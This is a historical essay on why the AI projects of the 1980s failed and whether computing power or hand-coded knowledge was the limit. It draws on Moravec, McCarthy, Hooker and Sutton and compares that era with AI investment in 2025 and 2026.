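OpenAI found little sign of AI's booms and slumps in the amount of computing that learning systems used. It suggested that growth was slow before 2012 because programs could use only so much computing and people were willing to spend only so much on it. Money was still a limit in 2012. In Epoch AI's simulation, 16 million graphics chips of the kind used to train AlexNet, costing about $5 billion, could have trained a model as large as GPT-4 in three months. Nobody had a reason to buy them until smaller networks had shown that more computing and more data kept improving results.

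## What the failures were taken to show about computing power

By the spring of 1995 Thinking Machines had stopped building computers, Japan had finished paying for the Fifth Generation project, and DARPA had dropped machine intelligence as a goal. Some people blamed the programs for these failures, and others blamed the special hardware. Later writers thought the ideas had come too early or had been tried on the wrong machines.

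### Knowledge was the obstacle, not speed

Jack Schwartz took this view in 1987, shortly before cancelling DARPA's contracts with two companies that were building general tools for expert systems. Specialists soon said much the same. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had co-edited a book on building expert systems, wrote in a 1992 revision of an encyclopedia article that nobody had a theory of how to organize knowledge so that a rule program could grow and stay intelligible. He made no predictions there about how fast the programs would run. A year later he judged that existing expert systems had "no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence". Gwern Branwen collected these remarks in *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's history of Strategic Computing.

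DARPA's programme is the best evidence that faster computers were not enough. DARPA hoped for expert systems with 30,000 rules, and computers fast enough to run them eventually arrived. But MYCIN, a program that diagnosed blood infections, had taken twenty person-years to reach 475 rules. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years, however fast the computer.

Faster hardware would not have given MYCIN broader knowledge either. McCarthy (2007) pointed out in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that the program had concepts for bacteria, symptoms and treatments but none for patients, hospitals or death. It gave good advice to people who supplied the common sense themselves.

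McCarthy went much further. He still believed, as he had in his 1976 reply to Moravec, that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them", and he saw no advantage in parallelism except speed. He argued that whenever a computer needs a huge amount of calculation to match a person, its designers have not understood how to do the task efficiently.

McCarthy's example was the board game Go, which computers still played very badly in 2007. He blamed this on the fact that nobody knew how to make a program divide a position into parts, analyse each one and then consider how they interact, as people do. About ten years later, programs beat the best human players by searching through possible moves and learning from games against themselves, without anyone first writing down how people divide a position. A small, clever program for a 1970s computer may still be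 possible, but progress did not depend on the missing understanding because computing could substitute for it.

Moravec had shown that progress followed computer speed in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) replied that many AI researchers had avoided those subjects because they seemed limited by speed. They had instead chosen subjects that seemed limited by how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no particular reason to expect faster computers to help with those.

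The weak point in this argument is the assumption that people have to supply the knowledge. According to Moravec, programs for reading printed text on the 10-MIPS computers of the late 1980s used hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, he wrote, programs began to learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones later learned everything that way. Speech recognition went in the same direction. In 1992 a program at Carnegie Mellon could recognize the speech of new speakers after learning from hundreds of hours of recordings by volunteers.

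If a program can learn what it needs to know, a shortage of knowledge may partly be a shortage of computing power. The census program was an early sign of this in the 1980s. The lesson therefore holds for handwritten programs, which most of the projects ran, but not for AI in general. Moravec conceded to Hanson that computing power would stop being the limit if a few researchers suddenly received an enormous amount of it.

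### Special machines lose to ordinary chips

Users and engineers also drew a lesson about hardware from these failures. In his replies to Hanson, Moravec described a 1992 sabbatical at Thinking Machines, where he tried to run a robot's mapping program on a CM-2 with 4,096 processors. The robot's sensor readings lay along rays, and the program had to add them to a map laid out as a grid. The processors had to exchange messages repeatedly to line up the two layouts, which slowed the program down.

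Moravec tried half a dozen versions on a sixteenth of a full CM-2 and never got more than about 40 MIPS, though a machine of that size could do about 160 MIPS on additions alone. His desktop workstation did 20 MIPS, so two of them would have done the same job more cheaply and with much less trouble.

He added that several AI laboratories had been given CM-2s of this size and hardly used them. Few AI researchers had a full Connection Machine, and those with a small one could not easily use its speed. The lack of a jump in AI after 1987 is therefore weaker evidence against Moravec's view of computing power than it first appears.

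Moravec thought that special hardware and its compilers generally took about five years to get working well, and that by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less. Lisp machines and the Connection Machine's one-bit processors fit this description. ICOT's engineers found something similar when KL1, compiled through ordinary C, matched the special features of their own processors.

Chess was an exception. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had only about 1,000 MIPS of general-purpose power, but its special chips examined chess positions as fast as a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer could have. IBM could justify chips that did one thing because beating Kasparov was a famous goal and the rules of chess were not going to change during development.

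Hooker (2020) explains in *The Hardware Lottery* that specialized computer designs became worth their cost again once microprocessors stopped improving at their old rate, roughly a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010.

Graphics processing units (GPUs), the special-purpose chips that made the difference to AI, already had a mass market, mainly in video games. They apply the same simple arithmetic to many points of an image at once, and training a neural network needs the same kind of arithmetic. Hooker, then a researcher at Google, compares two experiments on recognizing cats in images. The first, in 2012, used 16,000 ordinary processor cores. A year later, another group did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

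GPUs succeeded where the 1980s machines did not because, like ordinary microprocessors, they sold in large enough numbers to spread the cost of design. The 1980s cases therefore support the rule that chips sold in small numbers lose to chips sold in large numbers, which is narrower than the usual rule that specialized chips lose. For thirty years, the specialized chips happened to be the ones that sold in small numbers. Chips designed specifically for neural networks now have enough buyers, with enough money, to pay for each new generation.

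Some features of the old designs have also come back. Hillis calls GPUs "little Connection Machines" in Thiel's *Danny Hillis interview* (2016), because they too apply one instruction to many pieces of data. He notes that they have less of the communication hardware that semantic networks needed. Branwen sees another resemblance in the move to less precise arithmetic. Neural networks tolerate imprecise numbers, so designers have moved from 32-bit arithmetic towards 8 bits, and researchers have trained networks with one-bit weights. One-bit processors might suit such networks, although nobody in the 1980s built them for this reason.

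### Right but early

Branwen thinks expert systems and self-driving vehicles failed in the 1980s because they were attempted too early, when the methods were inadequate or needed computing power that did not exist. Roland and Shiman spend much of their book on DARPA's managers, but Branwen objects that people had little to do with the failures. The vision system of the programme's test vehicle, for example, mistook dirt on the tarmac for the edge of the road, and in autumn it was confused by low sun glittering on pebbles in the surface. When engineers gave the vehicle a camera that turned with the road, it swerved until it drove off the road.

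Later self-driving cars coped with such conditions by using neural networks trained on images. Branwen repeats an explanation from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the makers of AlexNet, that neural networks had not worked earlier because computers were thousands of times too slow, datasets were thousands of times too small, and some details of the networks were wrong. A more patient funder could have paid for work on the details, but not for a thousandfold increase in speed.

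Branwen argues that DARPA's spending was not wasted, because the vehicle led to the agency's later races for driverless cars and through them to Waymo's taxis. Some of the AI software was useful much sooner. A planning program called DART organized transport for the US military in the 1991 Gulf War, and DARPA's director, who was hardly a neutral judge, said that it repaid thirty years of the agency's AI spending within months.

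Hillis similarly described his own machine as "ahead of its time" rather than a dead end. Thinking Machines had tried neural networks on it and could show visitors a program that told a hammer from a pair of pliers, which Hillis admitted was pretty crude. Networks began to work well only once researchers had far more data and could run them thousands of times faster than on the largest Connection Machine.

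Hillis later founded Metaweb, which built a very large semantic network of facts, and Google bought the company. Google now uses such a network alongside keyword search. This supports the 1981 idea that a computer could search an enormous store of linked facts quickly enough to be useful. But Google's network runs on racks of ordinary processors, which Hillis compares to the CM-5, and it helps people find information without giving the computer common sense.

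Hindsight has probably shaped Hillis's account. When he explained the machine's purpose in 2016, he named networks of neurons before semantic networks, although he had built his case on semantic networks in the early 1980s.

"Early" also describes only some of what the projects tried. Parallel hardware, learning from data and driverless cars all succeeded later, but rule programs did not, however much hardware they ran on. Branwen observes that computers are now far faster than DARPA planned, and that expert systems still don't benefit from the speed. Some hardware disappointed too. Engineers of the period had high hopes for chips made of gallium arsenide instead of silicon, but decades later these still fill only a small niche. In 1990 nobody could have told which of the failed ideas would work later.

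### The hardware lottery

In Hooker's essay "The Hardware Lottery", a research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available computers and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. An idea that needs a machine nobody has built looks like a bad idea.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers invented back-propagation in the 1960s and reinvented it twice, and by 1989 they had combined it with the type of network later used to recognize photographs. Most of the field took about three more decades to accept that deep networks were promising. Hooker attributes much of the delay to hardware. Multiplying large matrices requires moving many numbers between memory and processor, and the von Neumann bottleneck slows this kind of work most.

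The essay names the Connection Machine and the Fifth Generation among machines that might have helped but did not, because their designers favoured logic programming in Lisp and Prolog. This criticism is fair to ICOT's machines, which ran only KL1, and to the CM-1, which had no floating-point hardware, but not to the CM-2, which had floating-point chips and ran back-propagation. The CM-2 could not have trained a network like AlexNet in a reasonable time because it was too slow, not because it was the wrong kind of machine.

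The hardware was missing, and the data did not exist either. Kahn (2025) adds in *Is an 'AI winter' coming?*, a history of AI's slumps, that rival statistical methods worked with less data and less computing. Hooker acknowledges that hardware alone is not enough, comparing research ideas to the happy families in *Anna Karenina*, which need everything to go right at once.

The hardware lottery explains the long wait for neural networks better than it explains the fate of symbolic AI, which worked with rules, logic and semantic networks. Symbolic programs ran tolerably on ordinary computers, Lisp and Prolog suited them, and companies and governments built Lisp machines, DADO and the PIMs especially for them. If hardware alone had determined which approach succeeded, symbolic AI should have won.

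Hooker worries mainly that chips built for today's neural networks make other ideas more expensive to try. Capsule networks, for example, which are designed to recognize objects from different angles, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and similar chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to language models. Most of these use a design called the Transformer, and chips tuned for it could leave rivals, including text diffusion models, without efficient hardware. A designer in the 1980s who built a machine around one theory of thought risked going out of business, while today the same choice could succeed commercially and still discourage better ideas.

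### The bitter lesson and the Fifth Generation

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, was more confident. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that use computing power are the most effective in the end, by a wide margin. He says most researchers plan as though their computing power will stay fixed, in which case the obvious way to improve a program is to put human knowledge into it. This helps at first and is satisfying. But computing gets steadily cheaper, the hand-built program stops improving, and a simpler method that can use the extra power overtakes it.

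Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing power. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching very deeply, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical programs beat those that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and neural networks later beat the statistical programs. Vision researchers gave up hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes. Sutton concludes that people should build only methods for discovering knowledge into programs, because the contents of a mind are too complicated to write down.

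General methods can run on special-purpose hardware, and Sutton mentions that the winning chess program did. The bitter lesson is therefore consistent with the rise of special chips for AI, and it gives no reason to prefer the ordinary chips that beat the Connection Machine.

Sutton does not discuss the Fifth Generation, but it fits the pattern he warns about, where knowledge built in by hand limits what more computing can do. ICOT's machines drew conclusions from rules and facts that people had written, so running them a thousand times faster would only have produced the same conclusions sooner. Japan built a great deal of hardware and got no intelligence from it, but that refutes only the cruder claim that hardware is enough.

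A defender of the counterexample could answer that ICOT did use search, one of Sutton's two methods. Its theorem prover searched through cases and could use as many processors as the institute had. But more search helps in chess because the rules are complete, so looking further ahead finds better moves, and the result of the game shows whether they were better. Searching the incomplete rules in a legal program more thoroughly only finds more of their consequences, and ICOT had no equivalent of a game result to show which conclusions were good.

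The Fifth Generation project is therefore consistent with the bitter lesson but tests only half of it. Hand-written knowledge failed to benefit from speed, but we cannot tell from the project whether learning would have succeeded, because learning from large amounts of data was not part of ICOT's plan. Its hardware was also small by later standards. The biggest PIM would have needed more than four years to do AlexNet's arithmetic, even if every instruction had been a useful calculation. The census program is a better example from the period, because it learned from examples and improved with more of them.

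Hanson's old objection also applied to Sutton, because AI researchers had considered chess, speech and vision limited by speed, and success there did not prove that computing could supply common sense. Language models changed this. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator 2026) describes them as another way to capture knowledge, learned from internet text instead of from experts. Nobody has checked all of that knowledge and some of it is wrong, but it is extensive and covers the everyday facts that Fahlman and Hillis expected people to type in. McCarthy wrote in 2007 that no program understood language well enough to learn much by reading. Learning from text has since become the main way to build AI systems.

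### Comparisons with spending in 2025 and 2026

The size of today's AI spending has revived interest in the 1980s. Senator puts commercial investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985 and corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024. *When it all comes crashing down* (2025), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that marketing had vastly overstated what the technology could do. Spending has kept growing. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for that year.

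Kahn compares the new data centres to Lisp machines, which workstations made unnecessary within about a year. Small AI models, which need far less computing than the giant ones they imitate, might make data centres unnecessary too. The comparison holds only if small models don't need large ones, as workstations didn't need Lisp machines. In 1998, Moravec expected robot makers to train programs on computers a thousand times more powerful than those in their robots, then copy the results into every robot. If small models get their abilities from large ones in this way, companies will still need big machines to make them.

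Japan offers the closest match, because its industry ministry is again paying for a national AI computer. The ministry has committed ¥1 trillion to its FRONTia Project, including ¥387.3 billion in the first year, according to IDC's *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026). The Fifth Generation project cost about ¥57 billion including its follow-on, and according to Tokyo Weekender's *Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project*, it never exceeded 1% of the Japanese electronics industry's annual research spending. Without adjusting for inflation, the new commitment is about 17 times as large, and its first year alone is nearly seven times as large.

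A company called Noetra will run the computer, with investment from 44 organizations including Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda. It aims to build AI models for robots and factories. Verdict's *Nvidia and Noetra join Japan in launching national AI infrastructure* reports that the computer will have 27,500 GPUs, at a site with 140 megawatts of capacity. ICOT designed its own processors, but Noetra is buying Nvidia's chips, which companies worldwide already program. This avoids ICOT's most expensive mistake but makes Noetra dependent on one foreign supplier.

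IDC, a market research firm, thinks the project depends less on the number of GPUs than on whether the 44 companies share data from their factories and products, which they regard as secret. Feigenbaum also had trouble obtaining knowledge, because his experts could not easily put what they knew into rules. These companies have the knowledge in a usable form but may not want to share it with competitors.

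The timetable resembles that of Strategic Computing, whose software was due before its computers. Noetra plans to have its first model, for language and reasoning, by March 2027, and the computing centre opens in June 2028. This gap should do less harm than the earlier one, because Noetra can train on other machines of the same general kind, while DARPA's contractors were waiting for a kind of computer that did not exist.

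The usual reply to these comparisons is that the 1980s machines had very few users, unlike today's systems. Kahn pointed out in 2025 that most of the funding for the current boom was private and that about 700 million people used ChatGPT every week. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Kahn's evidence of disappointment is also dated. It included a study in which programmers worked 19% more slowly with an AI assistant, but Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions the month before.

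The other part of the reply is that larger systems have measurably improved. Branwen cites experiments in which Google's and Facebook's image networks kept improving as their training collections grew from millions of pictures to hundreds of millions or more. Hooker was more doubtful in 2020, and pointed to an image network that had nearly doubled in size while its accuracy rose only from 78.8% to 80%, though that was one family of networks on one test. Language models kept improving as their makers spent more, from about $12 million for GPT-3, according to Hooker, to $490 million for Grok 4, by Epoch AI's estimate. Expert systems in the 1980s showed no such trend, because a faster computer did not make their answers better.

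These facts are good evidence against the view that today's AI will turn out useless, as Lisp machines did. They are weaker evidence against the warning that investors will lose money. Ahamed (2026), who compares today's boom to the American railway boom of the 1870s, agrees that people have taken up language models faster than almost any major technology of the past century, but the spending still frightens him. Railways worked and stayed in use, but the crash of 1873 still ruined many of their investors. Senator writes that a boom can end in disillusionment, as it did for expert systems, in a slow return to realistic expectations, or with the technology transforming the world as promised. Investors could lose a great deal of money even in the last case.
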